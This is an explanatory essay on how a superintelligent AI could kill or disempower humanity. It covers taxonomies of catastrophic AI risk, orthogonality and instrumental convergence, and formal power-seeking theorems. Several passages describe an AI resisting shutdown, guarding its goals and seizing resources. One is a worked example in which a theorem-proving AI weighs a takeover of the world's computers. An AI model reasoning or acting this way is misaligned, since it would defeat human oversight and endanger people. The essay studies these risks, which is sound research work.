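# How a superintelligent AI could kill humans even if its training did not fail

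## What does the claim say, and which routes to human death does it cover?

Some researchers hypothesize that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than people could cause the death of every human. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited scientists in the field, signed it. Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the AI industry think AI could kill the entire species within the decade.

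Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, make a much stronger claim than "could". In *The Problem* (2024), they write that if anyone builds it with roughly the field's current understanding and methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Most of the academic literature stays closer to the weaker claim. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) advise readers to take those arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof.

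Superintelligence here means an AI system, or a group of them, that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning, science and persuasion. This definition leaves open whether the system is conscious or has anything like human feelings. Bales and colleagues suggest "supercapability" as a better word, since the arguments only need a system that is very good at the tasks that help in gaining power. They add that having many capable systems could partly make up for each being less brilliant, because copying software costs little and a large population of such systems could together hold a lot of power.

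### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe predict different outcomes, and it is easy to lose track of which outcome a given piece of evidence supports. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines three such outcomes. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible collapse of civilisation means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost real influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it, even if the population is large and prosperous.

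Extinction is much the hardest of the three to establish. Disempowerment requires no disaster, while a disaster that killed billions would still fall short of extinction if some people survived. People live all over the planet, they depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and some would adapt. So even if AI could wreck the world's institutions, extinction would require a further mechanism that killed the survivors.

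Sienicki and Sienicki put the point in probabilities. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that comes about through AI, $E$ the event that humanity reaches any of the three endings, and $Q$ the chance of escaping all three once the catastrophe has happened. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(E \text{ without } C).$$

The second term covers outcomes such as a slow loss of influence without a catastrophe along the way. The formula is useful even though it comes without numbers. If $Q$ is close to 1, even an excellent case that $P(C)$ is large shows little about permanent outcomes. Extinction is only one of the events in $E$, so any probability given for "existential catastrophe" is an upper limit on the probability of extinction, which could be far lower.

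Public sources often group loss of control over AI with human extinction, though these are separate events and it takes an argument to show that the first would lead to the second. AI Impacts' 2024 *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* covers both extinction and a drastic limit on human influence over the long-run future. It cites typical expert estimates of around 5% for "human extinction or similar disempowerment", which don't give the probability of extinction alone. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a Common Dreams news report, places a warning by Meta's AI chief that people may lose control of superintelligence beside Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

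### Intelligence and final goals

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. A student who wants to be a doctor may study chemistry only to get there. Much of the case about AI depends on how final goals relate to intelligence. The standard statement of that relation is the orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

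Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He gives several answers to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is morally right and then want to do it. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, moral beliefs alone would not make the being act. If Hume was wrong, the being might still have standing desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might become extremely good at planning without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

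Bostrom concedes some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence in this narrow sense but deny that it supports the alarm about AI. They argue that a system could threaten humanity only if it were intelligent in a richer sense, able to reflect on its goals and revise them, and that such a system would look for ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. That seems a fair reply to the claim that reflection comes automatically with power, but it leaves open how a mind quite unlike ours would behave.

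A second objection, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is harder to answer. He argues that real AI systems will not get their goals at random from all possible goals. Human intentions, training data and technical limits will constrain them, so what matters is which goals they actually end up with. The thesis does not settle that question. Bostrom himself notes that it concerns logical possibility and implies nothing about how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. The thesis allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare, but it also means we cannot assume that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too wise to do harm.

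### The training-failure argument, and what it leaves out

The best-known route to extinction starts with how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a central technique, a system attempts a task, receives a reward signal, and changes in ways that earn more reward. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward may fail to capture what the designers wanted. One system, rewarded for in-game points in a boat-racing game, learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Second, the reward may be fine, but the system may learn a goal that matches it only in training. Another system, which had to gather apples and avoid monsters, learned to collect shields and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Now suppose a superintelligence has a final goal that is wrong in some similar way. According to the instrumental convergence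 thesis, agents with very different final goals will share certain instrumental ones, such as survival and resources, so the system seeks power. People compete with it for resources and may try to switch it off, which gives it a reason to disempower them. Its developers may see no warning, because a system can appear safe during development and become dangerous once deployed.

Suppose instead that training succeeds and the system has exactly the goal its developers intended. Bostrom concludes that we can then predict that the system will pursue that goal, and will do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. Whether this is good depends on the goal, who chose it, and what everyone else is doing with their own systems.

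The developers may have chosen an incomplete goal, one that leaves out something they would have insisted on had they thought of it. King Midas made this mistake and got exactly what he asked for. This case is close to a training failure, but the circling boat shows the difference. The boat is a training failure because its designers wanted a system that would win races. If they had really wanted points, the training would have succeeded, and the mistake would have been in their choice of goal.

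People may also give an obedient system a murderous goal to carry out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as people in all areas. If controlling an aligned AGI gives a group a decisive advantage over everyone else, that group could use it to dominate the world for malevolent ends. Safeguards could prevent such misuse for years and still fail after the systems, the institutions or the people in charge change.

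Several actors, each with AI that does what it is told, may end up in a war that none of them can stop. Firms and governments might also replace people with AI through decisions that are each sensible, with nobody directing the overall process, until the economy no longer supports human life. Finally, developers might succeed in building a system that acts on its own moral judgement, and it might judge that humanity should not exist.

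### Who, if anyone, meant to kill?

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveyed more than a dozen schemes for classifying such risks and found the choice of categories "fairly subjective". The scheme that best fits the question of human death is in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and use a decision tree to sort it into five classes, each illustrated with a short fictional scenario. The first class is unintentional omnicide, and the other four cover killing intended by states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself.

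The five classes are exhaustive because the first question, whether somebody intended to kill, has a yes-or-no answer. If somebody did, it was either a human or an AI, and a human intention belongs to a state, to some other organisation, or to people acting outside both. Showing that any class is likely to contain a real event takes separate work. The classes still provide a checklist, since preventing four of the five kinds of omnicide would leave humanity exposed to the fifth.

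The classes can overlap, since a government and its AI might both intend a massacre. Critch and Tsimerman make them exclusive by assigning each event to the first class that fits, in the order states, institutions, individuals, AI. The massacre therefore counts as the state's doing, and the AI class contains only cases where no human intended to kill. Reversing the order would move the massacre into the AI class without changing any fact about it, which is a reason not to read the tree as a measure of how much the AI contributed.

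"Intentional" is also wider here than in ordinary speech. An intent to kill some people is enough if it results in the death of almost everyone. Critch and Tsimerman compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which all the deaths count as murder if a murder leads to mass killing as collateral damage. A war that kills almost everyone therefore counts as intentional omnicide even if both sides expected to survive. Their scenario for unintentional omnicide is close to the boundary, because machines in it kill human protesters "as pests". It presumably still counts as unintentional because most people starve after farming becomes unprofitable, and the killing of the protesters doesn't cause those deaths.

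Omnicide differs from extinction because killing "almost all" humans leaves survivors, who might recover. Humanity could also die out without any killing, through infertility or falling birth rates, but Critch and Tsimerman set that possibility aside because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

The tree doesn't sort cases by whether training failed, and the classic training-failure story falls under more than one branch. A superintelligence with the wrong goal intends the omnicide if it kills people to stop them from interfering, but the omnicide is unintentional if the AI covers the farmland with solar panels and people starve as a side effect.

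### Sorting by argument and by cause

AI Impacts sorts arguments instead of events. Its list has ten:

- AI agents that are competent and do not share human goals
- AI as a second species that comes to dominate people as people dominate other animals
- loss of control because AI makes better decisions
- loss of control because events move too fast for people
- humans whose values differ from one another's and who gain the power to act on them
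- new technologies that are themselves catastrophic
- powerful systems whose workings nobody understands
- destructive competition among many agents
- the general riskiness of very large changes
- expert opinion

The compilers warn that these ten arguments often share scenarios and evidence, so counting them as ten separate dangers would be a mistake. The first two, for instance, largely describe the same takeover in different words. The last two give reasons to suspect that a route to human death exists, without describing one.

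The list also gives counterarguments, some of which apply to the routes to death that remain even if training succeeds. One is that the argument from differing human values applies to anything that gives people more power, so it doesn't show that AI is especially dangerous. Another is that developing a catastrophic technology does not make its use highly likely.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by cause. Malicious use is the intentional cause. The AI race is a structural cause, in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them, though this serves nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidental, like Chernobyl or the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and include the leak or theft of a dangerous system. Rogue AIs are the internal cause, which comes from the difficulty of controlling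 something more intelligent than its makers. Only this last category is mainly about the AI's own aims. The paper covers catastrophes of many sizes, so a cause it lists might not lead to extinction. The decision tree has no separate category for organisational accidents, because a leaked system could go on to kill with or without intent.

The routes match the three schemes roughly as follows.

| Route | Critch and Tsimerman | Hendrycks and colleagues | AI Impacts | Needs an AI that pursues goals? |
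|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training failure | AI, or unintentional | Rogue AIs | Competent agents, second species, black boxes | Yes, a goal nobody meant it to have |
| Incomplete goal | Unintentional, or AI | Rogue AIs (flawed objectives) | No exact match | Yes, an assigned goal |
| Murderous order | States, institutions or individuals | Malicious use | Differing human values, catastrophic tools | No |
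| War | States or institutions | AI race | Competition among agents | No |
| Gradual replacement | Unintentional | AI race | Loss of control through inferiority or speed | No |
| Moral judgement | AI | Rogue AIs, if anywhere | No exact match | Yes, with conclusions of its own |

The last column matters because researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will have goals in the relevant sense. Bales and colleagues point out that orthogonality and instrumental convergence both assume it will. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends this assumption. He argues that goal-directed systems are useful for complicated tasks, so designers will build them on purpose or training will produce them anyway. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that people can and should build advanced AI without such goals.

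If Drexler is right and developers take his advice, the routes marked "yes" become much less dangerous, but the others remain as dangerous as before. A system that only answers questions could help a murderer, weapons that follow fixed rules could escalate a war, and an economy could replace its workers with machines that each do one job well. In Chin's terms, an attack with AI-designed weapons is a danger of competence, where the harm comes from a model that works. Better training does not remove that danger, because a more capable and faithful system would make the attacker more effective.

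## Why would an AI with a harmless goal seek power?

In both the training-failure route and the incomplete-goal route, an AI whose final goal has nothing to do with hurting people ends up with a reason to gain power over them. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave one of the first full arguments for why this would happen in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

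Omohundro later summarized the part about survival in a line of *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot whose goal is to play good chess should keep people from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same argument about a robot told only to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Neither robot has to be conscious, afraid or programmed with a survival instinct.

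### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, explains where they come from. He argues that any system that acts to bring about a goal, whatever its internal design, gains a great deal from improving its own software, because the improvement benefits it for the rest of its existence. But a modification that accidentally changed its goal would do lasting damage, so the system has reason to study itself and spell out its goal before it modifies anything.

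Spelling out a goal means writing it as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Omohundro also expects the system to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off. An agent with no such inconsistencies behaves as if it maximised expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

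The other drives follow from there. The system protects its utility function, because an agent that loves books would do badly by its current values if somebody gave it the goal of burning them. It also protects itself. It acquires space, time, matter and energy because, according to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), most goals require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes.

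### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, though nobody has a drive to do it. His version of the thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five of these things and gives conditions under which each stops being worthwhile.

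| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still work for its goal | The goal does not extend into the future, or a copy can carry on the work |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals) | An agent that keeps its goal will go on pursuing it | Partners will only deal with an agent that adopts a new goal, such as keeping its promises |
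| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Good advice is available, or the extra intelligence costs more than it yields |
| Technological perfection | The same inputs produce more of what the agent values | Development costs too much, or the technology could threaten the agent's own stability |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Rivals already hold the resources, or the agent cannot use them cheaply |

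Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that stops needing intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock. It attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Nick Bostrom expects a superintelligence without rivals to face few limits on acquiring resources. Once it can build spacecraft that copy themselves, a single successful launch could eventually bring in the resources of a large part of the universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers to plan for that planet and defences to protect it.

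Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. One difficulty is that whether an action "raises the chances" of success depends on what it is compared with. Stealing a computer may make success more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than asking for one would. An agent choosing between plans cares about the second comparison, so an example has to say what the alternatives are.

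### A worked example: one hard theorem

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested that an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The Riemann hypothesis is a famous unproved conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Suppose a superintelligence has settling it as its only final goal, and its developers have given it one data centre. To use invented numbers, suppose it has a 60% chance of settling it there if nobody interrupts, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off before it makes any useful progress. Its overall chance of success is then $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$.

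If the system could rule out the interruption, its chance would rise from 54% to 60%. That gain is the whole argument for self-preservation, and the argument assumes *long-term planning*. The system has to compare entire futures, including ones in which its hardware has stopped. A program that only searches for the next line of a proof never makes this comparison. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers gave it to search, so more computing power would never lead it to consider its off switch. This is right about chess programs, but it doesn't apply to a system whose plans already cover the physical world, such as one that rents servers and schedules its own work on them.

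Suppose that using all the world's computers would raise the chance of a proof to 90%. The system has a reason to want them, provided it can't fully achieve its goal with less. If one data centre were certain to settle the problem by Friday, the rest of the world's computers would add nothing.

Other people own those computers and will try to stop the system from taking them. They may succeed, and then they will certainly switch it off. Let $f$ be the probability that an attempted takeover fails. The attempt beats staying in the data centre only if

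$$(1-f)\times 0.9 > 0.54, \quad\text{that is, if } f < 0.4.$$

So the argument also assumes *a real chance of success*. A system that expects to lose half the time does better to behave. It may do better to behave even when it would probably win, if it could get most of the computers by asking or paying for them. This means a system's conduct can change without any change in its goal. As its abilities grow, $f$ falls, and at some point the same calculation favours seizing power. Bostrom describes this change in an AI that calculates the decimals of pi. It cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields more decimals, but its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity.

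The remaining assumption is that the system has *no competing values*. Suppose a proof is worth 1 and the takeover would fail only 10% of the time. Attempting it then has an expected value of 0.81, which is 0.27 more than not attempting it. If the system also cared about the people whose hospitals and power grids run on those computers, and counted the harm to them as worse than losing 0.27 of a proof, it would not take the computers. The example leads to a takeover because it gives that harm zero weight.

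Russell's remedy is to give the machine the sole goal of realising human values and leave it uncertain what those values are. If a person then reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine is about to do something wrong, so letting them press it serves the machine's goal.

### Thorstad's three claims

How much of this carries over from an AI that cares about one theorem to the AI systems people might really build? The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual statements of the thesis run together claims of very different strength:

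- *Goal Realization*: there are several things, such as power, that would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

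Thorstad illustrates the gaps with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money modestly, by hoping that his employer pays him every month. Very few people seek total and permanent control over humanity, and he thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most people don't find the prospect appealing.

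The argument for extinction requires both Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and a further argument that the AI would kill the people it had disempowered. Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning makes a very good case for Goal Realization. It also supports Goal Pursuit if agents mostly do what helps them, within the limits of their other values. It supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit only if we also assume that those other values are weak.

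In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a companion paper on whether people could switch off a dangerous AI, Thorstad (2026) adds that survival may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with its goals taken together. He also notes that a catastrophe would ruin many final goals. For instance, a chess robot that wants to beat human grandmasters needs human grandmasters to exist.

An AI can be misaligned, in the sense of having goals that people would not want it to have, without being dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. A misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared about something else so much that achievable amounts of it would outweigh the disempowerment. Thorstad calls the first condition "catastrophic underweighting" and the second "rapid swamping".

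A defender of the thesis can reply that Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he is a decent person, while the orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence with no decency. But the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it doesn't answer Thorstad's question about which minds are likely.

I think a better reply — put without reference to any human analogy — concerns the words "a wide range".

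One sufficiently capable agent seeking that much power would be enough to cause extinction. But if most agents would not seek it, anyone who warns of extinction has to explain why somebody would build one that would. That explanation will come from how developers train AI or what they ask it to do. Convergence then explains only why an AI with a very narrow goal would be dangerous once it existed.

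### Goals that can be satisfied

Giving AI systems goals that they seem able to finish, such as settling one theorem or making 32 paperclips, might not stop them from seeking power. Bostrom argues that even the paperclip maker might acquire resources without limit. After making the 32 paperclips, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep checking as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

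Bostrom says this holds only if acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent. If the system is already 99.999% sure of its paperclips, all the resources in the universe can add at most 0.001 percentage points. A takeover would be a bad bet if it had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the paperclips destroyed, or if it slightly damaged anything else the system valued. The theorem prover in the data centre, by contrast, had 36 percentage points to gain from a takeover that was certain to work. An AI whose goal is nearly complete has very little to gain from power, though a pure maximiser would still take it if it could do so at no risk.

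Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to final goals that extend some way into the future, so an AI that cared only about the next hour would have no reason to survive beyond it. It could still do harm within that hour. It would also be of little use for work that takes months, which includes some of the work people most want AI to do.

### Systems that are only loosely goal-directed

The worked example assumes an AI that maximises a single goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios tend to assume this kind of agent, in which one overriding goal determines all the instrumental ones. It argues that a system obsessed with a single goal would be confined to a very small niche, and that present systems are trained on texts that express a great diversity of human goals and values.

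Having many goals does not by itself make an AI safe. Omohundro considers a robot that plays both chess and checkers and has to weigh one against the other, and computers would help it with both. To protect people, a system needs a goal that gives weight to their lives, and it could have a thousand other goals without that one. Training on human writing makes it more likely that a system will at least represent such a goal, but the goal may not govern what the system does under pressure.

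A deeper objection is that an AI might not maximise anything. Omohundro argues that it would, because inconsistent preferences lead to losses, but Bostrom himself doubts that these losses are always large. A bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets guaranteed to lose it money. But an agent that meets no such bookmakers, or refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent, and it saves the effort of making its beliefs consistent. Thorstad cites a 2025 paper by the philosopher Adam Bales for a related doubt about whether expected-utility maximisation is a good model of artificial agents.

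Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that "goal-directed" can describe either a system that relentlessly steers the whole future towards one outcome or a system that usually gets a job done by following a patchwork of habits. Commercial pressure clearly favours systems that get jobs done, but that alone doesn't show that it favours the relentless kind, which is the only kind with a strong reason to take over the world.

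Carlsmith argues that complicated tasks favour goal-directed systems, which is a good reason to expect more of them over time. His argument doesn't show how goal-directed they will become, and a company's ideal AI employee would stop well short of seizing the company. Weak goal-directedness therefore makes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit less likely, but a weakly goal-directed AI might still seek power in milder ways, such as holding on to a useful password.

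### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object specifically to goal-content integrity, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis can rely only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold for agents with any final goal.

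Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints that day but doesn't press the button, so the next day she no longer has the goal and doesn't paint. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time, because she paints while she has the goal and stops only after losing it.

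The obvious answer is that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. One critic argued this in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. When she decides, Marian still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she keeps that goal. Keeping it is a necessary means to her end, and an agent that declines a necessary means is means-irrational. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They hold that a goal is a special kind of means, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal when it fails to achieve it.

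Another participant in the discussion expressed the disagreement as a difference between two kinds of agent. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and $V_t$ the way the agent values states at that time. An agent might choose its actions so as to maximise either of these:

$$E\Big[\sum_t V_{0}(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad E\Big[\sum_t V_{t}(s_t)\Big].$$

The agent on the left judges the whole future by its current values. It will press the button, because an unpainted wall on the second day counts against the plan. The agent on the right judges each moment by whatever values it will have then, so it has no reason to protect its present goal and would gain by switching to one that is very easy to achieve. Southan rejects this as a description of the paper's argument, which is only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, not that agents will behave in any particular way. The formulas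 are still useful for prediction, because if developers build agents of the left-hand kind, those agents will guard their goals whether or not rationality in general requires it.

Southan concedes most of this. He accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental rationality. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to find that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires, even if they are picked at random. Both results can be true, because a bias towards preserving desires is weaker than a requirement to preserve them.

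The objection doesn't affect the other four items on Bostrom's list. An AI willing to change its goal could still want computers to pursue its current one. Its developers could correct it more easily, since it would have less reason to resist changes to its goal. But it would also have less reason to keep a goal that had been protecting people.

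## What do the mathematical results on power-seeking prove?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued mostly from examples, which can't show how many goals would lead an agent to seek power. Several researchers have tried to answer that question with theorems. The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), and most later work builds on them. Turner and colleagues fix a simple model of an agent and its surroundings, vary the agent's goal, and ask which actions would be best for most goals.

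### The model

The model is a Markov decision process, which resembles a board game for one player. It has a finite number of states, each a complete description of the situation. In every state the agent picks an action, which moves it to the next state, either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. Each state has a reward, a number that the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the agent as much reward as possible over time.

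Future rewards can count for less than immediate ones. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. An agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ values a reward three steps away at an eighth of its immediate value. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is very patient.

Shutdown is a terminal state, meaning that every action taken there leads back to it. The agent stays there forever and keeps collecting that state's reward, which might be high or low because nothing in the model makes being switched off bad in itself.

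### Power as average attainable reward

Turner and colleagues start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They define the power of being in state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E\big[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The terms are:

- $R$ is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. It represents one goal that the agent might have, and $R(s)$ is the reward of the state the agent is in now.
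- $V^*(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects under $R$, starting from $s$.
- Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and has no control over it.
- $E$ is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how probable each is.
- The fraction $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ rescales the result. A constant reward $r$ from the next step onwards adds up to $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by the fraction gives back $r$. Without it, power would tend to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

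A state's power is roughly the reward per step that a perfect agent could get from then on, averaged over goals. Suppose each goal gives every state an independent random reward, evenly spread between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two other states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three such states to choose from, the power is 3/4.

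Nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery, but a definition of power that assumes perfect play implies that you do, because some sequence of actions would have you buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues discuss this case and offer an alternative definition that uses the best policy the agent knows about. Neither definition refers to other agents, so an AI could gain power in this sense without anybody else losing any.

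### A hallway with four doors

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with four doors. One leads to shutdown, and each of the others leads to a room the agent can never leave. The agent can reach any of these four outcomes in one move. The rewards for the outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties.

An optimal agent picks the door with the highest reward. Nothing distinguishes the doors in advance, so each has a 1/4 chance of being the best, and the agent shuts down in one case in four. If there are $n$ rooms besides shutdown,

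$$P(\text{shutdown is best}) = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

which is one in a hundred when there are 99 rooms.

We can get the same answer without probabilities by counting the ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four doors, one to each. There are 24 ways, and 6 of them put the 4 on shutdown. In the other 18, some room is better than shutdown.

Someone who knew nothing about the agent's goal could reasonably put the odds against shutdown at three to one. But those odds reflect that person's ignorance. A particular agent has only one set of rewards, and if its designers managed to give shutdown the highest reward, it would shut down every time, even if it had a million other options.

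The count also weights every door equally. With 99 rooms, shutdown is best one time in a hundred, and so is each room. If people die in exactly one room, their death is as improbable as shutdown. So the count is a reason to doubt that an agent with random goals would choose to be switched off, but we can't conclude anything about human survival without knowing what is in the rooms.

### The two theorems

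Turner and colleagues extend this kind of counting to more complicated boards. To compare the options that two states offer, they list the patterns of future visits that the agent could bring about from each state, leaving out patterns that could never be uniquely best. State $s$ offers at least as many options as $s'$ if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern on the list for $s'$ into a pattern available from $s$.

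The first theorem is that *states with more options have more power under most permutations of the rewards*, where a permutation reshuffles which states get which rewards. Suppose $s$ has more options than $s'$, but some reward function gives $s'$ more power. Swapping rewards between states then produces a permutation that gives $s$ more power. Each permutation that favours $s'$ pairs with a different one that favours $s$, so at least as many permutations favour $s$ as favour $s'$. The same argument works for a probability distribution over reward functions.

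The second theorem is that *keeping options open tends to be optimal*. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a relabelled copy of the region that another action leads to, and each region can be reached only through its own action. Then, under most permutations, the action leading to the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal as the other action.

"Most" means only that the claim holds for at least half of the permutations, not counting ties. This is weaker than the three in four in the hallway example, where we also knew that the doors were equally far away.

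The condition about other routes to the same states also matters. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leaves three final states open, while another reaches only two of them but gets there sooner. If rewards are random and evenly spread, and the agent is very patient, the first action leads to a power of 3/4 and the second to 2/3. Yet the first is optimal only one time in three, because the quicker route is better whenever the best state is one of the two it reaches. An action that leads to more power in the formal sense is therefore not always the best one for most goals.

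A broader result covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. For any given state in which such an agent could stay forever, the agent ends up somewhere else under most permutations of its reward function. If that state is terminal, the agent can't leave it, so it has to avoid entering. In one position from the video game Pac-Man, moving left takes Pac-Man into a ghost and ends the game, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes available. Staying alive is optimal under most permutations, even though most of those reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

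Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the whole state, and that real tasks rarely meet those conditions. They only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the rewards won't be arbitrary.

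### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result from optimal decision-making to many imperfect ways of making decisions. The decision procedure must be "retargetable", which roughly means that reshuffling the rewards can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another.

That still leaves the problem that training doesn't choose goals at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses this by considering only the goals that fit what the agent did in training, which it calls the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" were both in the set. When researchers moved the coin,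 the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

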